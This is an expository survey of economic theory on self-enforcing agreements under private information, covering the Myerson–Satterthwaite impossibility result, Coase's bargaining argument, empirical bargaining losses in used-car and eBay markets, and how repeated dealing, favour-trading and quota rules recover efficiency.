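# Renegotiation under private information and the efficiency of self-enforcing agreements

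## Agreements that no outsider enforces, and what it means for one to be efficient

Each party keeps a self-enforcing agreement because it would lose more in future by breaking it than it would gain now. No court or other outsider decides who broke the terms or sets the damages. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) stated that a party stops only when the gain from stopping today exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. He used this condition to work out which sequences of prices keep a buyer and a seller dealing with each other, and when a group of sellers does better by competing than by colluding.

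Trade treaties are a leading example of agreements that no outsider enforces. *The Design of Trade Agreements* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2016) describes them as bargains among governments that each keep control of their own tariffs, with no authority above them to set policy, so any deal must be one the governments will keep voluntarily. Parties to such agreements can also renegotiate whenever they like, and each usually knows something the others cannot see. For example, a government knows how hard its domestic industries are pressing for protection, and a supplier knows its own costs. Economists have asked how much of the available gain parties in this position can secure. Answering this requires explaining why the parties keep their promises and defining "efficient" in a way that still applies when they have different information.

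### Why anyone keeps the promise

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, two parties simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets 3 and the other party gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. In a single round, cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), so both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

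Now let the game go on with no known end, and let both parties follow a simple plan: cooperate until someone cheats, then cheat for ever. Each party weighs the future by a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A patient party has a high δ. The two options are worth

- keeping the agreement: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- cheating today: 3 + 0 + 0 + … = 3

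and keeping it is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. In Telser's terms, a cheat gains 1 today and gives up 2 in every later period, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 1/2 that loss is 2, and the agreement holds. At δ = 1/4 it is only two thirds, and the agreement collapses.

The threat must also be one the parties would carry out. Here it is, because if one party is going to cheat for ever, the other gets 0 by cheating too and −1 by cooperating. Game theorists call a set of plans a perfect equilibrium when each party's plan is its best choice after any history of play, including histories in which someone has broken the rules. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled the unwritten terms between a firm and an employee in this way.

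The agreement fails if both parties know which round is the last. They will cheat in that round because no punishment can follow, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each party must also be able to see that the other has cheated. Equilibrium requires only that neither party can gain by deviating alone, but once the agreement has broken down, both would rather forgive and start again, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) to each instead of 0. The agreement is therefore not renegotiation-proof, which would require that it never reach a point where all parties would prefer to replace the rest of it with another credible agreement.

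An agreement can be self-enforcing and still be inefficient. Cheating in every period is an equilibrium. If the parties are patient enough, they can also sustain a plan to cooperate only every second period and cheat in between, with cooperation ending permanently if anyone cheats out of turn. This plan yields roughly half the gains from cooperation. It requires a δ of about 0.58, which is more patience than full cooperation requires, because each reward comes two periods after the last.

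When δ is below 1/3, no plan can sustain cooperation in every period, because permanent breakdown is already the harshest punishment either party can inflict. The parties can then do no better than the best agreement among those they would keep, which economists call constrained efficient. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied such agreements between a principal, who can commit to the current terms, and an agent, who can renege on them. He found that after a finite number of dates, every such agreement settles on the continuation that is best for the agent. A natural reading is that the prospect of good terms later gives the agent a reason to keep the agreement now.

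### What each party knows about itself

In the prisoner's dilemma above, both parties know all the payoffs. With private information, each party has a type, meaning whatever it knows about itself that others cannot observe. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), works through about the smallest possible example. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him. A buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls the types that would trade at more prices (the $0 seller and the $100 buyer) weak, and the other two strong.

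Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and then recommends whether to trade and at what price. Three terms describe what the mediator has to work with:

- A transfer is a payment, in money or in future favours, from one party to another. Here it is the price. Between governments it might be a lower tariff on some other product next year.
- The participation constraint is the condition that a party must do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. A seller who values the object at $80 will not sell it for $60.
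- A rule is incentive compatible when each type does best by acting as the rule intends for that type. Here that means the $0 seller must do at least as well by admitting to $0 as by claiming $80.

Splitting the difference means trading whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, at a price halfway between the two. This rule gives a seller whose value is $0 a reason to lie. If the buyer is honest, a truthful seller sells at $10 or $50 with equal chances, and expects $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells at $90 half the time and expects $45.

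The mediator can do better by changing q, the probability of a trade when one party is weak and the other strong, and y, the profit the weak party makes on such a trade. Two weak parties always trade at $50. The $0 seller then expects a profit of ½qy + 25 if he is honest and ½q(100 − y) if he lies, so he is honest only if q ≤ 25/(50 − y). The participation constraint caps y at 20, since a buyer who values the object at $20 will not pay more. Trading in every worthwhile case (q = 1) would require y to be at least 25, so the best the mediator can do is y = 20 and q = 5/6. A $0 seller who claims $80 to a $100 buyer then has a one-in-six chance of no sale, which keeps him honest.

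The first-best is the best outcome possible if all information were public. In the example, the object would then change hands in three cases out of four, for an average total gain of $35. The second-best is the best outcome possible when the parties need a reason to reveal what they know, and here its average total gain is $33.33. The shortfall of about 5% depends on the numbers in this example and may not be typical.

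Neither haggling nor any cleverer procedure can beat the mediator, because of a result known as the revelation principle. Whatever lies rational parties would tell in a bargaining procedure, a mediator could collect honest reports, work out those same lies on the parties' behalf and deliver the same outcome. Nobody would then have a reason to lie to the mediator, so no procedure can do better than the best incentive-compatible rule. The split-the-difference rule ignores the incentive constraint, and in one of its equilibria each weak party lies 60% of the time. By Myerson's trading probabilities, the two then realise only $20 of the possible $35.

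### Efficient when, and for whom

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when one judges the parties' welfare and whether one takes the incentive constraints into account. One can judge welfare before any party knows its type (ex ante), when each party knows only its own type (interim), or once all types are known (ex post). Myerson's example shows how the concepts differ. Each row below is an incentive-compatible rule.

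| Rule | Weak type expects | Strong type expects | Average over types | Chance that a worthwhile trade fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 20, q = 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 | 1 in 12 |
| y = 10, q = 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $15.63 | 3 in 16 |
| y = 0, q = 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 | 1 in 4 |

Both parties would choose the rule with y = 20 before learning their types, because it has the highest average payoff, and it is the only one of the three that is efficient ex ante. All three are efficient at the interim stage, because switching from any one to another makes either the weak types or the strong types worse off, and Myerson reports that no other incentive-compatible rule would suit every type better. None is efficient ex post, because each sometimes leaves the object with the person who values it less.

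Hahn and Yannelis (1997), in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, say that no single definition of efficiency suits every setting. For agreements that nobody enforces, the interim view deserves particular weight, because each party already knows its type when it decides whether to stay. A strong seller who agreed to y = 20 before learning his value expects to gain nothing from it once he learns it, and would much prefer y = 0.

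A rule that passes the interim test may not last either. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the parties might unanimously reject a rule that is efficient given the incentive constraints. They call a rule durable if it can resist such a vote, and show that efficient durable rules exist. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) examines how private information interacts with when parties commit to a rule. The optimistic arguments Crawford cites apply to parties who can agree before they learn their private information.

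### Coase's claim and what it takes for granted

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that parties who can bargain freely will reach the outcome that maximises the value of production, however the law assigns liability. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farm. Adding a third steer destroys a further $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 to keep it. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means forgoing that money. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd is the same size under both legal rules, and only the distribution of income changes.

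Coase did not state his result as a theorem. FindLaw's entry on the subject identifies the sentence that comes closest, which makes the result depend on a pricing system that works without cost and a clear initial assignment of rights. Four premises matter most for agreements of the kind discussed here.

Coase considered bluffing, as when a cattle-raiser enlarges his herd to draw a bigger payment, but set it aside as a preliminary that would not affect the final position. That is reasonable when information is public and each side knows what the other stands to gain. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, notes that in simple models with complete information bargainers settle at once and waste nothing. When values are private, bluffing prevents some trades, and Myerson treats the incentive constraints as one source of the transaction costs that Coase assumed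 away. He and Mark Satterthwaite had proved stronger results of the same kind in 1983 for continuous ranges of values. With private values, the initial assignment of rights also matters. If the person who values the object at $20 or $100 owns it from the start, the mediator can propose $50 and let them trade if both accept, and the object always goes to whoever values it more. No rule achieves that when the other party is the owner.

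In Coase's account, courts settle who has which right and enforce the deals the parties then make. Without a court, a farmer who has paid a rancher to keep only two steers has no remedy when a third appears, except to stop paying the next year. Whether that threat is enough to deter the rancher depends on the discount factor, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Coase's argument assumes that transfers are costless. In another of his cases, a farmer clears $2 a year from a strip of land where cattle do $3 of damage, and the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the strip uncultivated, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. If more than a third of the payment were lost in the transfer, there would be no deal. Parties that compensate each other with concessions or future favours may well face such losses.

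Myerson's second-best rule relies on the parties being able to commit not to reopen the deal. The mediator must call off one trade in six between a $100 buyer and a seller who claims $80. When that happens, both parties can see that they would still gain from trading, and both want to. If they expect to trade later at the same price, a $0 seller no longer risks losing the trade by claiming $80. He then expects $40 from lying and $35 from telling the truth.

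## Why a single negotiation between privately informed parties loses some gains

No rule could deliver every worthwhile trade in Myerson's example, but with other numbers one can. Suppose the seller values the object at $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at $0 or $3, all with equal chances. The only worthwhile trade is between the $1 seller and the $3 buyer, and a fixed price of $2 brings about that trade and no other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives this case to show the limits of its theorem, under which some loss is unavoidable when the parties' values can fall anywhere within a range.

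### The theorem and its premises

A seller owns a single object that is worth c to him and v to a buyer. Each knows only his own figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that:

- c can be any number between some lowest and highest figure, and so can v, with no gaps in either range.
- The two ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- c and v are independent, so a party's own figure tells it nothing about the other's.
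- Participation is voluntary, so the participation constraint applies to each party once it knows its own figure.
- No outsider adds money. The seller receives what the buyer pays.
- Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

Under these premises, no incentive-compatible rule transfers the object exactly when v is greater than c. The revelation principle extends this result to every bargaining procedure.

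### Why the gains do not stretch far enough

If a seller with cost c sells with probability p, a seller whose cost is lower by a small amount e could claim to have cost c, get the same terms, and gain an extra e whenever the sale went through. To keep him honest, the rule must give him an expected gain at least e × p higher than that of the seller with cost c. The seller with the highest possible cost may have an expected gain of zero, and adding up these steps from there gives the minimum expected gain for every other seller. The same reasoning applies to buyers in the other direction, starting from the buyer with the lowest value.

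Now suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the parties trade whenever v exceeds c. A seller with cost c then sells with probability 1 − c and must expect a gain of at least (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all sellers. A buyer with value v buys with probability v and must expect a gain of at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two parties must therefore receive at least 1/3 between them on average. Trade happens half the time and creates an average gain of 1/3 when it does, so the total expected gain is only 1/6, and an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

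Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, reach the same result with a shorter argument. A mediator can make honest reporting optimal by giving each party the whole gain from trade. The buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so each is better off by v − c. A party's report affects whether the trade happens but not the price that party faces, so nobody gains by lying. However, the mediator loses v − c on every trade. Any other rule that is both efficient and incentive compatible gives the parties the same expected payoffs, less a fixed charge on each. In the uniform case, a seller with cost 1 and a buyer with value 0 expect no gain, so they would refuse to take part if charged anything. The mediator therefore cannot recover the loss.

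For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. It equals the probability that the seller's value c is below t times the probability that the buyer's value v is above t, integrated over all prices t from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest. The subsidy is positive whenever the ranges of the two values overlap.

### The best that two parties can do

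Without a subsidy, the rule has to exclude some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform case the average gap between v and c must be at least 1/2 among the trades that go through, but under efficient trade it is 1/3. Excluding the trades with the smallest gaps loses the least. If the parties trade only when the gap is at least g, the average gap is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g = 1/4. The table compares this rule with three others.

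| Rule (c and v uniform between 0 and 1) | Chance of trade | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever v exceeds c (needs a subsidy of 1/6) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/4 (best feasible) | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Price fixed in advance at 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/2 (best for a broker) | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

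The best feasible rule loses 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains. A fixed price does nearly as well and is much simpler. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information loses at most half the full-information gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The last row is the rule that would maximize a broker's profit if the parties could trade only through him. He would keep half of the gains that remain.

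A simple bargaining procedure can reach 9/64. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices, and otherwise they do not trade. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with cost 0.3 then asks 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they do not trade, although both could have gained.

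Each party can now work out the other's figure from the price he named, so both know that there was 0.2 to share. Like Myerson's second-best rule, this rule works only if the parties can commit to walk away, which Ausubel and colleagues calculate they must do in 7 negotiations out of 32. Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) models parties who cannot make that commitment. The seller makes repeated offers until the buyer accepts one. Sellers with a low figure have more to gain from trading, so they are more impatient and quickly name a price that reveals their figure. Sellers with a high figure ask for more than any buyer would pay, which is credible because they lose less by waiting. The parties trade late instead of not at all, which is why economists often read strikes as a sign of private information.

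Delaying trade does not avoid the theorem's limit. If both parties discount the future at the same rate, a trade delayed until its value has halved is worth the same as a one-in-two chance of trading today. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that the limits on one-shot rules also apply to bargaining of any length, so in the uniform case no pattern of offers and delays can yield expected gains of more than 9/64.

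### What happens when a premise fails

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that are efficient, incentive compatible and free of subsidy, but some types expect to lose by taking part. In the uniform case, the mediator could charge each party 1/12 to cover the subsidy. Both would sign before learning their own cost or value, since each expects to gain 1/6 before the charge. Once they learn it, every seller with a cost above about 0.59 and every buyer with a value below about 0.41 would rather leave. Without a court to enforce the agreement, only the prospect of a later loss could keep them in.

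The $2 price in the opening example works because the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that if every value in between is also possible, however unlikely, no rule is fully efficient. The $2 price would still capture nearly all the gains if the chances of those values were tiny. The theorem establishes that there is a loss but not how large it is.

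Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer (1987) studied partners who each own part of an asset and want it to go to whichever of them values it most. A sole owner has reason to overstate his value, and a would-be buyer has reason to understate his. A half-owner does not know whether he will buy or sell. If he overstates his value, he may have to buy the other half at too high a price, and if he understates it, he may sell his own half for too little. According to Ausubel and colleagues, two partners with uniformly distributed values can always dissolve the partnership efficiently as long as neither owns more than about 79%. At that limit, the squares of the two shares add up to 2/3. The sum is 1/2 for equal shares and 1 for a sole owner, the case in which Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out guaranteed efficiency.

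When the parties' types are correlated rather than independent, a mediator can use each party's report to check the other's. Suppose each value is either high or low, and each party thinks the other's value matches its own with probability 0.6. The mediator attaches a bet to any claim of a high value. The claimant wins $2 if the other party also reports high and loses $3 if not. An honest claimant breaks even on average, while a party that falsely claims a high value expects to lose $1. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in the 1980s, and Ausubel and colleagues cite work by Thomas Gresik and by McAfee and Philip Reny showing that efficient trade may then be possible between a buyer and a seller.

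Such bets probably would not help much where nobody can enforce payment. The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If the probability is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the mediator needs stakes of about $25 to make the same lie cost $1, and a party that had just lost such a bet would have a strong reason to walk out. The method also depends on both parties agreeing about the probabilities. Parties that meet often can instead limit how many times each may claim a high cost.

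**Risk neutrality.** Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's utility is its money plus the value of the object. They found that efficient trade is possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on what a party will pay, also makes it possible, and argue that realistic levels of these can be enough. This may be the most serious challenge to the theorem's practical importance, although it is less clear how it applies when the parties are governments or firms and the "payments" are favours.

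Relaxing the premise that each party's value depends only on its own information makes matters worse. Ausubel and colleagues analyze a version of George Akerlof's used-car problem, in which the seller knows the quality of the object and the buyer does not. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the object is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times its quality to the buyer. Every trade is then worthwhile. But at any price t, only sellers with quality below t accept, so the average quality on offer is t/2, which is worth 3t/4 to the buyer, and he loses money at every price. No other trading rule can produce any trade unless the object is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller. Agreements in which one party's hidden risk would harm the other have a somewhat similar structure.

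### When only the fallback is private

In all these cases the parties are unsure whether a deal is worth making. Parties to a standing agreement may know that a deal is worth making and be unsure only about how well the other would do without it. Van Damme and Lang (2024) studied this situation in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*.

Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, and each privately knows the value of its own fallback, which is between $10 and $40. An even split gives each party $50, more than any possible fallback, so they can always reach an efficient agreement by splitting evenly. The theorem does not apply, because a deal is always worthwhile.

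An efficient rule cannot adjust the terms to the parties' fallbacks. If a party could get better terms by claiming a $40 fallback, a party with a $10 fallback would make the same claim, and nobody could check it. The usual deterrent is to attach a risk of breakdown to such claims, as Myerson's mediator does by calling off one trade in six. Here every breakdown wastes money, so an efficient rule cannot use one. A party with a strong fallback must therefore expect the same payoff from the agreement as a party with a weak one.

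This is fairly obvious when the fallbacks are independent. Van Damme and Lang proved that it also holds when the fallbacks are negatively correlated, provided that every combination of fallbacks is possible and the parties can trade off their payoffs at a constant rate, as they can when dividing money. They had expected it to fail in that case, since a party with a weak fallback would have good reason to believe that the other's was strong. If the trade-off rate varies, the result still holds when the fallbacks are independent or when one party has at most two types.

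The finding conflicts with standard negotiating advice, which is to improve your alternative to a deal in order to get a better deal. That works if the other side can see the alternative, but a party whose alternative is hidden can use it to get better terms only by risking no deal. Some established theories of bargaining under private information predict outcomes that vary with the parties' alternatives, and so they also predict some breakdowns. Van Damme and Lang are reluctant to conclude that efficiency must be given up. If the parties cannot commit to a breakdown, they will renegotiate when one occurs, and they may refuse the bargaining rule in the first place because they foresee this.

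All of this depends on a division that every type prefers to leaving. If each party's fallback could be as high as $60, the two could add up to more than $100, and parting would sometimes be efficient. Van Damme and Lang report that no efficient rule is incentive compatible in a similar model by Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl. It therefore matters a great deal for a self-enforcing agreement whether everyone can be sure it is worth keeping.

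### How much real negotiators lose

Measuring the loss is difficult because the researcher cannot see the parties' values either. A failed negotiation may be a waste, or it may be the right outcome because the seller values the object more than the buyer does. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, avoids part of this problem by studying the wholesale auctions where American dealers buy used cars.

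Each car first goes through an auction in which the price rises until one bidder is left. If the final price is below the seller's secret reserve price, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the price, quit or make a counteroffer. The house then relays offers until someone accepts or quits. Larsen had records of about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010, including the offers in failed negotiations.

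He estimated buyers' values from the auctions. A bidder does well to stay in until the price reaches his own value, so the final price is roughly the second-highest value among the bidders, and he could work back from the distribution of these prices to the distribution of values. He could only set bounds on the distribution of sellers' values. If half of the sellers facing a certain price accept it and a fifth quit, then between 50% and 80% of sellers must value their cars at less than that price, because the 30% who make a counteroffer could value theirs above or below it.

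Larsen estimates that the parties lost 17–23% of the possible gains on cars sold by dealers, and 12–20% on cars sold by large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Over half of the failed negotiations were between a buyer and a seller who could both have gained. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss is unavoidable, but this accounts for only a small part of the total. Under the best feasible rule, the parties would still have lost $9–59 per negotiation. In actual bargaining, they lost a further $377–1,123 on dealers' cars and $223–834 on the institutions' cars.

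Larsen does not determine what causes the rest of the loss. Haggling with private information on both sides has many equilibria, and the parties may have settled into a very wasteful one. Exchanging offers by phone may be a poor procedure. The best feasible rule may also be an unfair standard, since designing it requires knowing the exact distributions of values. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, offers some evidence that the way the talks are conducted matters. Among the auction-house employees who relay the offers, high performers are 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers, because they get the parties to agree sooner. If the employees handled similar cars and clients, private information cannot explain that difference.

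Larsen's estimates assume that sellers never accept less than their value or walk away from more, that everyone is risk neutral, and that the parties' values are independent given the features of the car that both can see. If buyers suspected that sellers were hiding defects, the problem would be closer to Akerlof's. Larsen thinks this is a minor concern, because the auction houses require disclosure and the sellers were not the cars' previous drivers. He also treats whatever a party expects from trying again elsewhere as a fixed part of its value. His figures therefore describe what a given pair would gain if their own negotiation were efficient, not what would happen if the whole market improved.

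Evidence from consumer markets supports the same conclusion but is less detailed about the size of the loss. On eBay, sellers can use the Best Offer feature to let buyers propose a price below the listed one. According to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, each side has 48 hours to respond and can make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 25 million listings. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as models with complete information predict, and most of the others ended in delay or disagreement. These patterns are consistent with private information, but they are not enough to determine how many of the failures were wasteful.

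Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, put bounds on the eBay parties' values. Their weakest assumption is that people accept and reject offers rationally. A stronger one is that a party who values the item more never makes a lower offer. For the median product, they estimate that 37% of negotiations fail even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A 2021 draft put the figure at 43%, so it is probably best to treat it as approximate. This is the share of negotiations that fail, and the share of value lost may be much smaller, as it is in the uniform example.

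## Whether repeated dealing restores efficiency

Parties who deal with each other only once can deter exaggeration only by risking or delaying the deal, but those who will meet again can also compensate each other through future treatment. If a party that claims a favour today has to give one up later, it will claim only when today's favour is worth more to it than the later one. Such exchanges can recover much, and sometimes all, of the efficiency a single negotiation loses, if the parties are patient enough.

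### Favours as currency

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have secretly agreed to charge $10, the most that customers will pay. No court would enforce this agreement. In each period, each firm's cost of supplying the whole market is equally likely to be $2 or $8, and only that firm knows which. These costs are the firms' types, and they are transitory, meaning that each firm draws a new one every period. The firms earn the most if the one with the lower cost serves the whole market, for an average combined profit of $6.50 a period. If they always split the market regardless of cost, they average $5.

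The firms could report their costs, give the market to the firm with the lower report, and split it when the reports match. But a firm with a cost of $8 would then always claim a cost of $2, because the claim gains it an extra half of the market, worth $1 to it, whatever the other firm reports.

One extra rule solves this. If a firm wins the market by reporting a lower cost, then in the next period it sells nothing when the two reports match, and the other firm serves everyone. Half the market is worth $4 when both costs are low and $1 when both are high, and each case occurs a quarter of the time, so the penalty costs the firm $1.25 on average. A high-cost firm that claims a low cost gains $1 now and loses an average of $1.25 in the next period, so it is honest if the discount factor δ is at least 0.8. A low-cost firm gains $4 by reporting its cost truthfully, so it still does. The penalty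 causes no inefficiency because it only moves sales between firms whose costs are equal.

Each firm must also resist charging $9.99 and taking the whole market. The temptation is greatest for a low-cost firm that is sitting out a tie, because it could gain $8. If cheating leads to ordinary competition forever, in which each firm averages $1.50 a period instead of $3.25, both firms will keep to the agreement when δ is at least about 0.82.

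*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) proves that when costs can take only finitely many values, firms with a discount factor above some threshold below 1 can earn the same profits as if all costs were public. A high-cost firm gives up sales now and expects a larger share later, which the other firms give back when their costs equal its own. If costs can fall anywhere in a range, exact ties almost never happen, so giving back market share will usually mean that a higher-cost firm sometimes makes the sale.

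### The folk theorem with private information

A folk theorem is a result showing that patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the result to games in which players cannot see everything the others do, and also covers models in which players have private information.

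Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. The group can then tell who probably cheated and punish that player by giving more to the others, so nothing is wasted. Two partners who see only that their joint output is low cannot do this, because either could have shirked, so they have to punish both. In the example above, each firm reports its own cost. If one firm misreports, the frequencies of its own reports change and those of the other firm's reports do not.

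The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It applies when discounting is "sufficiently little", but it doesn't specify how patient a particular pair of parties must be. It shows only that efficient outcomes are possible in equilibrium, and permanent cheating is usually an equilibrium too. Some of the equilibria rely on punishments that all the parties would rather cancel when the time came. The theorem also assumes transitory types.

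### How much patience traders need

Athey and Miller (2007) give numerical results in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*. They have the buyer and seller from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem meet every period, with new values each time. They also impose a stricter condition, that neither party can gain from lying or leaving even after learning the other's value. They do so because parties who know each other well can often find out more than they are supposed to, for example by spying or waiting for the other to speak first.

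Suppose an outsider is willing to cover any imbalance in payments. The mediator of the previous section can then pay each party the whole gain from every trade, less a fixed charge, which is 1/12 in the uniform case. Many types would refuse to pay this charge in a single deal. When the parties deal repeatedly, the worst outcome for a party in any period is to pay 1/12 and not trade. It will still stay if the later periods, which are worth an average of 1/12 each after the charge, make up for this loss. They do when δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ is at least 1/2. Athey and Miller prove that the same threshold is enough in general.

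This requires an outsider with unlimited money. The mediator's payments vary with the gains from trade while the charges are fixed, so the balance drifts at random and will eventually exceed any limit. If payments must instead balance in every period, full efficiency is impossible however patient the traders are, and for a wide range of distributions they can do no better than a fixed price. Full efficiency would require each trader to receive the whole gain from a trade, but promises about the future can only move value from one trader to the other.

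A limited account, such as a credit line backed by the traders' own wealth, is more realistic. The traders trade efficiently while the balance is in the middle of its range. If it gets too low, they give up some worthwhile trades to rebuild it, and if it gets too high, they skip trading and make a withdrawal. The table gives results for uniform values.

| Who covers imbalances | Discount factor | Share of possible gains |
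|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed price) | Any | 75% |
| Limited account | 0.67 | 90.1% |
| Limited account | 0.95 | 98.9% |
| Limited account, payments tuned to the distribution | At least 0.93 | 100% |
| Outsider with unlimited money | At least 0.5 | 100% |

The results depend heavily on the strict standard of honesty. If honesty only has to be each trader's best choice on average, given what they believe about the other, the folk theorem applies and sufficiently patient traders can be fully efficient without an account. Athey and Miller also let traders punish a breach by never trading again, which they acknowledge is essentially the same as assuming that traders can commit not to renegotiate.

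### Quotas on claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes a rule under which the parties group many similar decisions together, and each party must claim each type exactly as often as that type normally occurs. The rule requires neither money nor a record of debts.

Suppose two hospitals share a mobile scanner that can be in only one place each day. The scanner is worth 10 a day to a hospital with high need and 2 to one with low need. High and low need are equally likely, and each hospital's need is independent of the other's and of its own need on other days. If the hospitals simply announce their needs, both will always announce a high need, the scanner will go to one of them at random, and its average value will be 6 a day. Sending it wherever the need was greater would raise this to 8.

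Now suppose the hospitals plan 20 days at once, and each must mark exactly ten days as high-need. If only one hospital marks a day, it gets the scanner, and otherwise they toss a coin. Marking a day raises a hospital's chance of getting the scanner from 1/4 to 3/4. This increase is worth 5 on a high-need day and 1 on a low-need day, so each hospital marks its high-need days first. Exaggerating one day's need would use up a mark the hospital wants for another day.

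Some marks will still be false, because a hospital may have 12 or 8 high-need days instead of ten. Over 20 days, the number of high-need days differs from ten by 1.76 on average, so about 9% of the hospital's marks must be false. This share shrinks as the hospitals link more days.

| Days linked | False statements | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|
| None (both always claim a high need) | 50% | 6.00 |
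| 2 | 25% | 7.00 |
| 4 | 19% | 7.25 |
| 20 | 9% | 7.65 |
| 100 | 4% | 7.84 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7.95 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that this holds generally. As the number of independent copies of a decision grows, the losses due to private information become negligible, and every equilibrium of the linked rule approaches the target. Groups of parties cannot profit by coordinating their lies. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens one of the paper's bounds, which was too tight, and shows that the share of lies still goes to zero.

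In the scanner example, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes about four times as many days. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a rule for a buyer and seller who trade many identical items at once. The rule has a richer set of possible reports, and the loss under it shrinks exponentially.

A quota is harder to run in an ongoing relationship, where needs become known one day at a time and the parties care more about today than about next month. A hospital with a low need on day 1 can gain 1 by marking that day anyway. If this leaves it without a mark for a high need on day 20, it loses 5δ¹⁹, where δ is its daily discount factor, so it waits only if δ is at least about 0.92. With 100 days, δ must be at least about 0.98. Longer blocks force fewer false statements but require more patient parties.

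The quota must also match how often each need occurs. A hospital that has a high need on only 30% of days but must mark 50% of them as high-need will misreport at least a fifth of its days. If only the hospital knows its true frequency, nobody else can set the right quota. The hospital must also have a reason to comply with the quota. If it has used up its marks and then has a week of emergencies, it will accept going without the scanner only if the rest of the arrangement is worth more to it than using the scanner that week.

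### When types change slowly

Many costs and political pressures last longer than one period. When a party's type is persistent in this way, its behaviour today reveals something about its type tomorrow. Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games With Markovian Private Information*, studied types whose next value depends on the current one. They assumed that every type can eventually change into every other, that one party's changes are independent of the other's, and that the parties can talk and see each other's actions. Under these conditions, patient parties can get as close as they like to almost any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than a certain minimum. Like the quota rule, the method works even if the parties cannot transfer payoffs to each other.

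This result also concerns the limit as δ approaches 1, and firms must be more patient when costs are persistent. Suppose each firm in the $10 example keeps its current cost next period with probability 0.9. Firms whose costs differ today will then have equal costs next period only 18% of the time, compared with 50% when costs are transitory. The winner therefore rarely has a tie to give up and takes longer to repay its debt.

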